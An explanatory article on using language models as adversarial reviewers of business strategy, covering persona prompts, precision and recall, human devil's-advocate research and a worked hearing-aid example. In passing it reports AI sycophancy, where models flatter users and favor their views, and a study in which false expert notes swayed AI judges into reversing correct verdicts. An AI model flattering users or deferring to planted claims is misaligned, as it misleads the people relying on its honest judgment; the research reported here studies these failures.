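# AI reviewers in adversarial roles: how well skeptical directors, hostile competitors and regulatory lawyers played by AI check another AI's strategy work

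## What an AI reviewer persona is and how a review is run

An AI reviewer persona is a role that a person assigns to a language model when asking it to criticize a piece of work. The role might be a skeptical board member, a rival firm's head of strategy or a regulator's lawyer. Firms already use language models to draft business plans, market-entry memos and investment cases. Some then instruct a second model to attack the draft, hoping to find a weak assumption before a board or a competitor does.

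The author model writes the document, and the reviewer model reads it and raises objections. They may be the same product, with the reviewer started in a new session, or products of different companies. Each specific objection is called a finding. Some findings describe flaws the document does not have, so an adjudicator, usually a person and sometimes a third model, decides which ones are valid.

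### Language models and the tendency to agree

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and picks from the likely ones. The text so far is called the context. It includes the prompt, which is the instructions and documents the user has entered, and the model's own earlier replies, so an opinion the model gave earlier affects what it writes later.

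Developers train a model on a very large body of writing and then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, and the adjusted models lean towards agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. A model asked for a second opinion on a design will therefore tend to approve it, as Moreira (2026) notes in *IACDM*, a method for developing software with AI. Reviewer models working from text alone do find real errors, though far from all of them, so Moreira's further claim that a model without outside tools cannot distinguish correct output from plausible output at all is too strong.

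Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* that an AI assistant tuned to a firm's mission may reinforce the leadership's mistakes. They propose an "adversarial" assistant that tests how the firm applies its own values. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment.

An AI reviewer can sound skeptical without judging more skeptically. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives an example in which a user posed as the philosopher John Locke and asked Gemma, a Google model, to evaluate his theory of knowledge. Gemma flattered him and agreed. When the researchers altered the model's internal computations to push it towards a skeptic persona, it respectfully disagreed. But when they made it choose between two fixed answers, it chose the same one as the unaltered model. This is a single example, which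 the researchers offer only to illustrate phrasing, but a reviewer persona could have the same problem.

### From draft to revision

Suppose an author model has written a plan for a hearing aid maker to sell directly to customers online instead of through clinics. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives a simple procedure for checking such a document. The user works with the model until the text is finished, opens a new session containing only the text and a standard review prompt, and takes the findings back for revision. A strategy review also needs criteria that people have written beforehand and a decision on every finding before anyone changes the plan.

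The criteria come first because they determine what counts as a flaw. Under Song's general criteria, the reviewer checks whether the facts are right, whether the document contradicts itself, whether it would work in its intended setting, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether something important is missing. For the hearing-aid plan, people who know the business would add narrower criteria, such as whether the plan gives a source for the cost of winning each customer and which rules on selling medical devices apply. If each criterion carries a score, the list is called a rubric.

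The persona prompt comes next and tells the reviewer model who it is supposed to be and what to do. It goes into a fresh context because the old one contains the user's stated hopes for the plan and the model's own reasoning in favor of it. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models correct an error in their own output with how well they correct the same error presented as someone else's. The blind spot, meaning the shortfall on their own errors, averaged 64.5%. Tsui tested models that do not reason at length before answering, so the figure may be lower for those that do. Copying the plan into a new session takes almost no effort and presents the model's own text as someone else's.

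Song's prompt requires a location, a description, an error type, a severity and a suggested fix for each finding. A strategy memo has no line numbers, so the reviewer should quote the sentence it objects to. For example, if the plan assumes that 5% of buyers will return the device, a usable finding quotes that assumption, states which criterion it fails (it has no source), and explains what happens to the margin if the true figure is 20%. The adjudicator can then check in seconds that the plan contains the claim. When the plan omits something, the reviewer can only name the section where it belongs, and these findings take the longest to judge.

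Adjudication, or deciding what to do about the reviewers' findings, is easy to skimp on. Moreira requires an explicit decision on every important finding: fix the problem, or accept the risk and write down why. Critical findings must be resolved, while suggestions can wait. Several reviewers raise objections, but a single party answers them and a human settles the trade-offs. The human operator accepted the results without running anything in only one of the twelve software projects in Moreira's trial, and four defects surfaced in that project after approval. One project proves little, but approving work without checking it is a familiar way to miss defects.

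Revised work can go through review again. Song ran the procedure on the paper that describes it, and the first fresh session found 15 errors. A later session that focused on the references found that 7 of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names, which the earlier reviewer had not flagged. Another round can therefore be useful if it looks for something different. Moreira's rule is to stop when the design has changed by less than 15% since the previous version and no critical finding remains open. The 15% threshold is a design choice that isn't based on measurement.

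### Precision and recall

Suppose the hearing-aid plan has 10 real flaws. The reviewer raises 20 objections, and 7 of them describe different real flaws. Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer found, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of objections that describe real flaws, here 7 out of 20, or 35%. The other 13 objections are false alarms, and the 3 flaws the reviewer didn't raise are misses.

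Raising either precision or recall tends to lower the other. A reviewer that objected to every sentence would miss very little but give the adjudicator too many objections to check. A forced-fault instruction (an order that the reviewer must find something wrong) encourages reviewers to object too much. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the example, F1 is about 47%.

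Real scores can be much lower. Song had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 documents in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and then had the same model review them in a fresh session. It raised an average of 4.5 findings per document, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Precision was 31.5%, recall 27.1% and F1 28.6%. Only matches with planted errors counted as correct, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real flaws.

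The experiment also compared reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the old one. A second review in the old session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh session. A single review in the old session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to tell them apart. The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat every alternative, but Song later found that the records of one run could not be verified, dropped that run and withdrew the claim. The remaining difference may partly reflect language, because the fresh sessions answered in English and the old ones in Korean. The case for using a fresh session in strategy work therefore rests more on the blind spot Tsui reported, and on the fact that a fresh session costs little to run, than on a proven gain.

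The fresh reviewer caught 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the contextual ones, where the text seems sound but would fail in its intended setting. This is discouraging for strategy work, because a bad strategy usually has contextual errors. Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the real flaws, so a firm can estimate precision from the adjudicator's decisions but cannot observe recall. To estimate recall, it could plant a few flaws in a copy of the plan and count how many the reviewer finds.

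### Four parts of a persona prompt

A prompt that asks an AI to play a hostile competitor usually contains four separate things, and people tend to credit the persona for all four.

| Part | Wording in the prompt | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You run strategy at our largest competitor." | Which subjects come up, and how expert the objections sound |
| Tone | "Be ruthless." | How harsh the wording is, and how strictly the reviewer grades |
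| Criteria | "Check that every revenue figure has a source." | What the reviewer looks for, and what counts as a flaw |
| Information | "Here are last year's return rates." | Which claims the reviewer can recognize as wrong |

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took real requests in which users had assigned a model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and ran each one with and without the role on eight models. With the role, seven of the eight scored higher on expert depth, four of them by 18 points or more, but all eight became worse at following explicit instructions, by 17 to 30 points. Answers given in a role were also longer, which left more room for unsupported specifics; in one model, a third of these were statistics. An AI reviewer given a role could therefore base a finding on a made-up market figure or leave out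 a quotation the prompt asked for. Most of the tasks involved producing something, so the results don't settle whether an expert role improves criticism, which researchers have tested separately on scientific papers.

Assigning a model the role of critic also doesn't guarantee that it will oppose a claim. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), researchers cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic of the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which mainstream economics supports. The model supported the claim in 2 of 5 runs. The researchers attribute this to its training overriding the role. A critic that declines to attack sound claims spares the adjudicator some false alarms, but it will also decline to attack false beliefs it shares with the author model, which the role was meant to catch.

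A reviewer's tone can be set separately from its role, as two published prompts show. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a devil's advocate that joins a group choosing a supplier. Its prompt instructs it to agree with the others first and then raise its doubts gently. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, instead made their design critic deliberately adversarial, because the professional designers they interviewed wanted sharp criticism.

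In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) varied the tone of the prompt from rude to deferential and kept the scoring rubric the same. Eight models graded how well passages answered search queries. Seven showed small or unstructured changes. The eighth, a DeepSeek model that had been more lenient than human graders, became stricter at both extremes and so agreed with the humans a little more. Zhang and Li interpret this as a change in strictness, with no sign of better discernment. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so tone was not the only thing that varied, and grading search results is very different from judging a business plan. Still, the study gives little reason to think that telling an AI reviewer to "be ruthless" makes it more insightful.

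The evidence for criteria is stronger. *RubricReviewer* (2026) is a system that reviews scientific papers against a rubric. When its developers removed the rubric and had the model write reviews directly, recall fell from 80.5% to 53.2%. Most of the rubric's coverage came from general criteria that suit any paper, while paper-specific and field-specific criteria each added about two points. This suggests that a good standing checklist could help a strategy team, although RubricReviewer relies on a specially trained model and a checklist typed into a prompt may help less. The wording of the criteria also matters. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), loosening a safety rubric from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and nearly every flip went the way the new wording implied.

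Moreira argues that criteria are preferable to a persona because the model's tendency to agree can soften a hostile character, whereas a criterion requires the model to report on a particular kind of failure. The method uses up to 19 "lenses", each a question about one kind of failure, such as what the design assumes without declaring it. Similar work with human reviewers had mixed results. In the 1990s, software engineers had reviewers read the same document as a user, a designer or a tester. Early experiments favored the practice, but a later replication found that the perspectives did not differ in what they caught. Moreira's lenses did differ. Across twelve projects, every lens found at least one defect that no other lens found, and the average overlap was 11%. These results don't show whether the defects were real, and a single model generated all the findings.

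Last year's return rates would let a reviewer catch a false assumption that hostility alone would not reveal, but including someone else's verdict among the facts can lead the reviewer to a wrong conclusion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade the work of other AI agents and have tools to check it. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found requirements unmet, or met when the work had in fact failed. The judges then reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In most of these reversals by the two Anthropic judges, the model investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the supposed expert.

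Phrasing made the largest difference. Stating that a flaw was present swayed the judge far more than asking it to check for one, and on four of the five datasets it was easier to persuade a judge to fail good work than to pass bad work. A reviewer told that "the board already thinks the pricing is weak" will probably object to the pricing even if it is sound. Asking the reviewer to "check whether the pricing covers returns" is much safer.

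### Human forerunners

Organizations appointed critics long before AI. In 1587 the Catholic Church began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, a role known as the devil's advocate, which lasted until 1983. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) and adds that when the Church considered Mother Teresa's case, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud and sincerely believed it.

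A red team takes the adversary's side and tries to defeat a plan, and the hostile-competitor persona comes directly from this practice. The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in 2007, changes the question people are asked rather than the role they play. Before a project starts, its team imagines that it has already failed, and each member writes down why. This lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep quiet. A model doesn't have that reticence, and telling it that the plan failed is the kind of assertion that swayed the judges in Brown and colleagues' work. The objections from a model's premortem may therefore need to be judged more carefully than those from people.

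Experiments on assigned critics go back decades, and the early results favored using them. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), groups in a laboratory worked on a strategy problem by one of three methods: consensus; devil's advocacy, in which part of the group attacks a proposal; or dialectical inquiry, in which one side also argues for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Both forms of assigned conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision.

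Part of the reason, according to Schweiger and Sandberg's *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989), is that groups with assigned conflict outperformed the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. It is less certain which of the two conflict methods works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups on a planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

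Nemeth asked whether a person told to disagree has the same effect as one who really does. In the first study, begun in 1998, four people sat behind partitions and discussed a personal-injury case by computer. All of them initially favored low compensation. Each then saw scripted messages that supposedly came from the others. Sometimes one of these others argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but people who faced the sincere dissenter went on to consider both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held.

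The follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tried to find a version of the technique that worked. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed the same script in every condition. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, including the one known to believe the position, who differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been assigned it.

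Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found much the same with 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members really favored different options were less likely to look only for information that confirmed their preference, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Broestl and colleagues cite the 2001 study as evidence that groups do better with a devil's advocate, which is close to the reverse of its result. The two lines of research are still compatible because they make different comparisons. Groups with an assigned critic do better than groups that are trying to agree, but worse than groups in which someone really disagrees.

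A language model instructed to disagree is always in the position of the assigned critic. Readers know that somebody ordered its objections, and nobody can win the argument by changing its mind. A leadership team that reads twenty objections from a machine and finds an answer to each may therefore become more confident in its plan, much as Nemeth's participants did. But because the experiments used the same script in every condition, they measured how a critic's sincerity affects listeners and could not measure whether an objection was right. If the hearing-aid plan counts the same revenue twice, that finding is correct no matter who raised it or why, so checking findings one by one against the text depends much less on the critic's conviction than a discussion does.

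Han and Martelaro's experiment comes closest to testing this with an AI critic. They had 45 design students draft a new version of a city's complaints website and then divided them into three groups. One reflected alone, one read written steps for thinking through conflict between stakeholders, and one received pushback from the adversarial agent, whose prompt contained the same steps. Students in the agent group knew that its objections were synthetic, but they still reported more reconsideration and made more improvements to their proposals than those who reflected alone. So did the students who only read the steps. The agent added more conflicting viewpoints, and its group generated and discarded more ideas. No group faced a person who sincerely thought the design was wrong, so the experiment gives a firm no reason to replace a sincere critic on its board with an AI one.

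## Reviewing a strategy memo with a director, a competitor and a regulator

Few people who review strategy documents with a language model publish both the prompt and what they did with the answers. Three published examples are detailed enough to follow: a review of an engineering strategy, a review of an IT budget proposal, and a prompt that accountants can run on their own advice. None is an experiment, but they show how people run these reviews and which checks they leave out.

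### Three published uses

In *Reviewing a strategy with an LLM*, Will Larson, who writes about managing software engineers, has a model review a strategy without giving it a persona. He had used a model to help draft the strategy, which covers how a company should make software architecture decisions. He then gave the draft to a reasoning model (he suggests OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both now several generations old) and told it to look for reasoning errors and unsubstantiated claims.

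The model had more context than that one line. Larson works in a project, a workspace whose files go into the context of every conversation, and *Generating systems models with an LLM* explains that his project includes the text of his own book on engineering strategy. The book gave the reviewer standards that the prompt doesn't mention. Someone who copies the line into an empty session leaves those standards out and may get vaguer objections. In *Co-writing strategy with an LLM*, Larson describes a similar problem with drafting, where a bare question about strategy gets a very general answer.

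The model's objections covered the draft's reasoning, evidence and omissions. According to the model, the draft didn't clearly connect its diagnosis to its policies, and it cited only companies where similar policies had worked. It also offered no evidence for its claim that senior engineers spend a lot of time in architecture debates, and some of its targets were arbitrary. The most important omission was a plan for testing the strategy, and Larson considered its absence probably the draft's biggest gap.

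He found the feedback useful but far too long, and chose three points to act on. The company should measure how long the architecture review group takes to respond, in case the group becomes a bottleneck, try the process for four weeks in one department before extending it to all of engineering, and drop arbitrary targets such as 90% compliance with a documentation rule. He then told the model how to handle each point, including putting the pilot in a note and not inventing replacement targets, and it produced a revised strategy.

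None of these three points addresses the unsupported claim about senior engineers, although Larson had agreed that the objection to it was valid. If those engineers lose little time to debates, part of the case for the strategy disappears. The model could only point out that the evidence was missing, and somebody would have had to ask the engineers to get it. Larson also doesn't report how many objections were wrong, what a colleague would have found in the same draft, or how the strategy worked in use. The judgment that the revision was much better comes from Larson, who wrote it.

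Before presenting a budget proposal, Tim Neilen worried that the finance chief would find a hole in it within five minutes. *Stress test your documents with AI stakeholder perspectives* describes how he gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, seven roles: chairman, finance chief, operations chief, outside technical adviser, business owner, security chief and a "Chaos Agent". The Chaos Agent must assume that the proposal will fail and work backwards to explain why. It may not be polite or hedge, and it must end its review by naming the single most likely reason for failure. This is a premortem in which the model isn't allowed to answer that the plan is sound.

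Neilen lists nine gaps from the first round. The chairman role objected to a missing budget, a vague staffing plan and no stated return on investment. The technical adviser noted undefined disaster recovery targets and the risk of losing a key person. The operations role found no support model and judged that one piece of automation was in the wrong quarter. The business owner recommended adding a section on engineers' productivity and a governance model. Eight of the nine are omissions or vague points, and only the automation finding disputes something the plan proposed. A checklist covering budget, staffing, support and governance would have caught most of them. Neilen calls the Chaos Agent powerful, but his list contains nothing from it, so his account gives no evidence about what hostility added.

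Over nine reviews and five versions, the document changed from a list of what the IT department would deliver into a request that set out the investment, the risks and the decisions needed from the board. Neilen says that every gap would have come up in the real meeting, but he fixed the gaps beforehand and doesn't report what the directors asked, so nobody can tell whether he is right. A simple test would be to save the AI findings before the meeting, write down every question the directors ask, and count how many the AI missed. That would come closer to measuring recall on a real document than anything in his procedure.

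He advises fixing any gap that four out of five perspectives raise. But one model played all the roles, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. He borrowed the idea from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "LLM Council", which uses different models. He also advises asking for criticism explicitly, with good reason. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. This shows that a default review leans towards the author, but not that asking for criticism removes the lean.

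The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, the profession's national body, runs an online library of prompts. ICAI's *The "Devil's Advocate" Simulator* is for accountants who are about to send a client an audit qualification, a tax opinion or business advice. ICAI credits it to a contributor, Shailesh Salimbhai Wadhawaniya. The user pastes in a draft with a sentence of context, such as advice to a manufacturer to lease its equipment instead of buying it. The model must then act as a hostile board of directors combined with a strict regulator and produce four things:

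- three regulatory risks the draft has not fully addressed, with the section or standard quoted where applicable
- three hard questions about numbers from a skeptical finance chief
- any conflicts with the profession's code of ethics
- one alternative that would reach the client's goal with less risk or more efficiently

The user answers the questions, and the model grades the answers from 1 to 10 for persuasiveness and technical accuracy.

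ICAI describes the format of the resulting report but prints no example, so there are no findings or revised draft to assess. The most serious problem visible in the prompt is its quota of three regulatory objections. If a draft has one real regulatory risk, at most one of the three objections can be right, so precision on that part cannot exceed 33%. If the draft has six, recall cannot exceed 50%. Asking the reviewer to list every risk it can support with a quoted rule, and to say if there are none, would avoid both limits.

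Grading the replies may also encourage the wrong behavior, because an accountant can raise the score by arguing better without changing the draft, and the prompt doesn't include a revision step. Scoring persuasiveness rewards the same defensive thinking that Nemeth found in people who faced a devil's advocate.

The legal reference is out of date as well. The prompt tells the regulator to focus on the Income Tax Act 1961, among other sources. CBDT's *Income-tax Act, 2025 comes into force from 1st April, 2026* (2026), a notice from India's Central Board of Direct Taxes, announced that a new act had replaced it. According to the notice, the underlying tax policy is unchanged, so a reviewer following the old prompt could raise a sound objection but cite a section of the wrong statute. That error is easier to overlook than a plainly wrong objection, and models are already known to invent legal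 authorities. Anyone who uses a regulator persona should attach the current rules and date them.

### An invented plan with five planted flaws

The following example is invented, and nobody has run it as a test. A hearing-aid maker wants to start selling in a neighboring country, and an author model has drafted this plan:

1. Online sales open in March. Orders ship from the existing warehouse.
2. First-year sales of 4,000 devices at €900 each bring in €4.2 million.
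3. Each device costs €500 to make and deliver. Marketing costs €700,000 and customer support €500,000. First-year profit is €1 million.
4. The firm commits €1.5 million before the first sale: the marketing and support budgets, plus €300,000 of opening stock.
5. The market leader charges €990 for a similar device, so the firm keeps a €90 price advantage throughout the year.
6. The factory has spare capacity for 4,000 more devices a year.

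The arithmetic error is in the second line. Selling 4,000 devices at €900 brings in €3.6 million, so with costs of €3.2 million the real profit is €400,000. The plan also omits the licence that the new country requires from any firm selling medical devices to its residents online. It makes no allowance for a price cut by the market leader. It breaks the board's rule that the firm may spend no more than €1 million on a new market before the first annual review. Finally, the claim about factory capacity is false. Last month the production manager promised most of the spare shift to a chain of clinics, which leaves capacity for only 1,500 extra devices a year, and nobody has written this down.

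People at the firm set four criteria before the review:

1. Every total follows from the figures in the plan.
2. The plan names each licence that local law requires and the date by which the firm will hold it.
3. The plan shows the profit left after the market leader's most likely response.
4. Spending stays within the limits set by the board.

Each persona then gets a short prompt, the criteria that concern it, and a document that the author model didn't have.

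- Director: "You are a non-executive director who must vote on this plan. The board's spending limits are attached. Recalculate every total and compare the spending with each limit. Quote any sentence you object to and show your working. If the plan passes, say so."
- Competitor: "You set prices at the market leader. Your price list and sales figures are attached. Work out the cheapest response that would hurt this plan in its first year, and the plan's profit if you make it. Quote the assumption your response defeats. If no response is worth the cost, say so."
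- Regulator: "You are a lawyer at the medical-device regulator. The current rules on online sales are attached. List each requirement that the plan fails to mention and quote the rule. Use only the attached text. If the plan meets the rules, say so."

All three prompts allow the reviewer to report no problems, and none of them suggests that the plan is weak. Hints of that kind swayed the judges in Brown and colleagues' work.

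| Planted flaw | Director | Competitor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue is €3.6 million, not €4.2 million | Yes, by recalculating | Probably, when working out the profit | Unlikely, as its task includes no sums |
| No licence for online sales | Only if the model happens to know the rule | Only if the model happens to know the rule | Yes, from the attached rules |
| No allowance for a price cut | Possibly, as a general worry | Yes, with a figure | No |
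| €1.5 million breaks the board's limit | Yes, from the attached limits | No, it has not seen the limits | No, it has not seen the limits |
| The factory lacks the capacity | No | No | No |

The entries show the errors each reviewer could catch, but a real model might miss any of them. Song's results suggest that a contextual error, such as the missing response to a rival, would be harder to find than the wrong total.

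The reviewers in this example rely mostly on the criteria and the attached documents to find problems. A reviewer with no persona could also find the breach if it were given the board's limits and told to compare them with the plan. A spreadsheet would show that the total is wrong. The role probably matters most for the competitor, because it changes the question from whether the plan is correct to how someone else would respond to it.

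The competitor's answer also takes the most judgment to assess. Suppose the leader cuts its price by €100, to €890, and the firm keeps its €90 advantage by charging €800. The firm's revenue falls to €3.2 million, which only covers its costs. But if the leader sells 60,000 devices a year, a general cut of €100 would cost it €6 million, more than the firm's revenue. Offering the discount only to online buyers would cost €1 million if there are 10,000 of them. A reviewer that predicts a general price war has therefore found a real gap in the plan but made an unlikely forecast, and the adjudicator has to judge the two separately. Models also tend to favor some strategies over others, which may influence what the competitor persona proposes.

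All three reviewers miss the false capacity claim because the fact that contradicts it is not in the plan, the attachments or anything the model learned in training. The claim is plausible and fits the rest of the plan. A harsher tone or a fourth persona would not supply the missing fact. The capacity claim is also the most expensive of the five flaws. Each device contributes €400 towards €1.2 million of marketing and support. Sales of 1,500 devices would cover only €600,000 of that, so the plan loses the other €600,000 in its first year.

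A fifth criterion could partly close the gap by requiring the memo to give a dated source, either a person or a record, for every claim about the firm's own operations. Any of the three reviewers could then object that the capacity claim has no source. They would make the same objection to the €500 unit cost, even though that figure is correct. The review can therefore produce a list of questions, but only the production manager and the finance department can answer them.

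### What people do with the objections

Getting an answer from the production manager depends partly on how people talk to each other, and a recent trial tested whether a model can help with that. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, divided 414 people into 138 groups of three and had each group choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. All members saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two facts that the others didn't. Candidate A was the best by the rule the participants had learned, with four "exceptional" ratings against three each for B and C. But each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could be confident in choosing A only if its members shared their private facts.

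In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat. After new messages, it scored how helpful each of three kinds of intervention would be and sent the highest-scoring one if its score passed 70 out of 100. It could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate by naming the group's favorite and making a case for a rival. It didn't know the candidates' ratings. Of the 46 groups without the model, 15 (32.6%) chose A unanimously. The model wrote to the whole group in 46 other groups and to each member privately in another 46, and in each set 26 groups (56.5%) chose A unanimously.

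The trial doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. Nearly everyone received a summary, but 76% of participants saw a devil's advocate message in the whole-group version and 56% in the private one. The two versions did equally well. Success also required a unanimous vote, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously at all. Some of the gain may have come from helping groups that already leaned towards A to reach agreement, rather than from criticism.

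For the hearing-aid plan, the prompts to quiet members are more interesting. In the whole-group version, the model's instructions listed which member held which kind of information, such as teaching or funding, but not the ratings. Groups in this version revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about candidate A, against 1.7 without the model. A firm could similarly give a reviewer a list of who is responsible for what, so that the claim about factory capacity leads to a question for the production manager. Strategy is harder than the trial in one respect, because the participants knew what kinds of facts mattered and had them on a sheet, whereas a production manager may not realize that a promise to a chain of clinics is relevant to a plan for another country.

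A longer list of considerations doesn't necessarily lead to a better forecast. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis et al., 2026), 348 people who had been responsible for business strategy watched two crowdfunding pitches and predicted which startup would do better. The startup selling a water-filtering bottle raised its money, delivered on time and reached the shops, while the one selling a charging and storage device for power sockets did none of these. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes for each pitch. The chatbot played no hostile role. When asked for pros and cons, it gave ten of each, with weights, from an investor's point of view, using only the pitch transcript.

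Participants identified the two startups' strengths and weaknesses before choosing. The researchers counted how many categories, such as costs, market size or ease of imitation, each person covered across both startups.

| | Categories covered, no chatbot | Categories covered, chatbot | Correct choice, no chatbot | Correct choice, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 4.10 | 9.42 | 62% | 66% |
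| Three minutes per pitch | 3.23 | 4.15 | 54% | 65% |

The increases in correct choices, unlike those in breadth, were not statistically significant. The 11-point gain under time pressure might still be real, because the study was too small to rule out an effect of that size. When the researchers repeated the test with another pair of startups, a milk frother and an electric wagon, the chatbot improved forecasts under time pressure by a statistically significant amount. Each version also tested only one pair of companies, so the overall result is closer to "no reliable improvement" than to "no effect".

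The way the chatbot worked may partly explain this. It offered ten objections to the startup that succeeded and ten to the one that failed, so the number of objections didn't show which was weaker. ICAI's fixed quotas have the same weakness. The chatbot's objections to the failed startup included limited brand awareness and strong competition, which apply to most young companies. It also had no information beyond the pitch, much like a persona reviewing a plan without attachments.

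Participants who used the chatbot reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists and decisions, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. With no time limit, they covered more categories but wrote fewer points in each, 1.59 on average compared with 2.39. These results support Larson's decision to cut a long review to three points, if someone who knows the business does the cutting. His own selection shows that a short list can still leave out an important objection.

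People may also rate an AI's arguments highly without acting on them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the donations were no different. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), by contrast, participants judged two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, then read a model's argument against their answer, and about a third reversed their judgment. The researchers didn't test human counterarguments, so the effect may not be particular to AI. The dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so the study can't show whether the reversals were improvements. A team could similarly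 abandon a good plan because an AI reviewer argued fluently for a mistaken objection.

Rank affects the outcome too. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", chose a team leader and a contractor. The instructions led the seniors to prefer the stable option and the junior to prefer a more ambitious one, and the seniors could influence the junior's pay. When a model posted counterarguments every eight messages, the juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and the outcome, but the groups still decided the way the seniors wanted about 80% of the time. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

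*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with 48 people that found the same rise in satisfaction. One senior participant said the model's objections were a useful trigger at first but easier to ignore as the discussion went on. This is a single comment, but it suggests that running many rounds of AI review on the same plan could teach directors to skim the objections.

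The 24-group study also tested a version in which the junior could privately send a dissenting view to the model, which rephrased it and posted it as its own, hiding that a person had disagreed. The juniors typed somewhat more in this version but felt less safe, rating their psychological safety at 3.17 out of 7 on average, against 4.25 with no AI. Several said that the group had overlooked their points once the model voiced them. If the firm collected staff objections to the hearing-aid plan through an AI reviewer, the board might treat the production manager's warning about capacity as one more generated objection. The warning would probably carry more weight with the production manager's name on it.

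## Scoring business ideas: assigned roles, human rubrics and averaged judgments

Researchers need a benchmark to measure how well a model judges strategy, and startup competitions collect expert scores that can serve as one. Several experiments therefore ask a model to score a business idea, or to choose the better of two, and check how closely it agrees with experts. A score is cruder than a finding because it doesn't show the author what to fix, and two judges can give a plan 6 out of 10 for opposite reasons. But researchers can collect thousands of scores cheaply and change one part of the prompt at a time, which shows how much of a verdict comes from the plan and how much from the role, the wording or chance.

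### An early comparison with investors

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, obtained the 731 plans submitted over ten cycles of a business school's startup competition and kept the 138 that were entirely text. Three to five investors had already scored each plan on ten criteria, such as the team, the financials and the innovativeness of the offer. The researchers had a model score each plan from 0 to 100% on the same criteria three times, then averaged the results.

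The model's averages and the investors' averages had a correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. One set therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other, which is the square of the correlation. Even a perfect judge would not have reached 1, because the average of only three to five investors contains errors of its own.

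Agreement was highest for the financials (0.57) and the team (0.46) and lowest for whether the product met a real customer need (0.24) and how innovative it was (0.21). Any careful reader can grade the budget and the founders' experience from the plan, but judging whether the idea is new or whether anyone wants it depends on a market that the plan describes only from the author's side. The investors may also have disagreed more among themselves about novelty, which would lower that figure however good the model was. A high overall correlation can hide weak agreement on the questions a board finds hardest.

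The same researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only the problem section from each of ten real applications to a startup accelerator (a program that funds and coaches young companies) and had it write the rest. Then 250 people with investing experience rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had written. They scored the model's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher than the originals and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. The model's versions did better only against applications that the accelerator had rejected. So even a model that is weak by today's standards could write plans that experienced readers found respectable, and a favorable first reading by investors is weak evidence that such a plan is sound.

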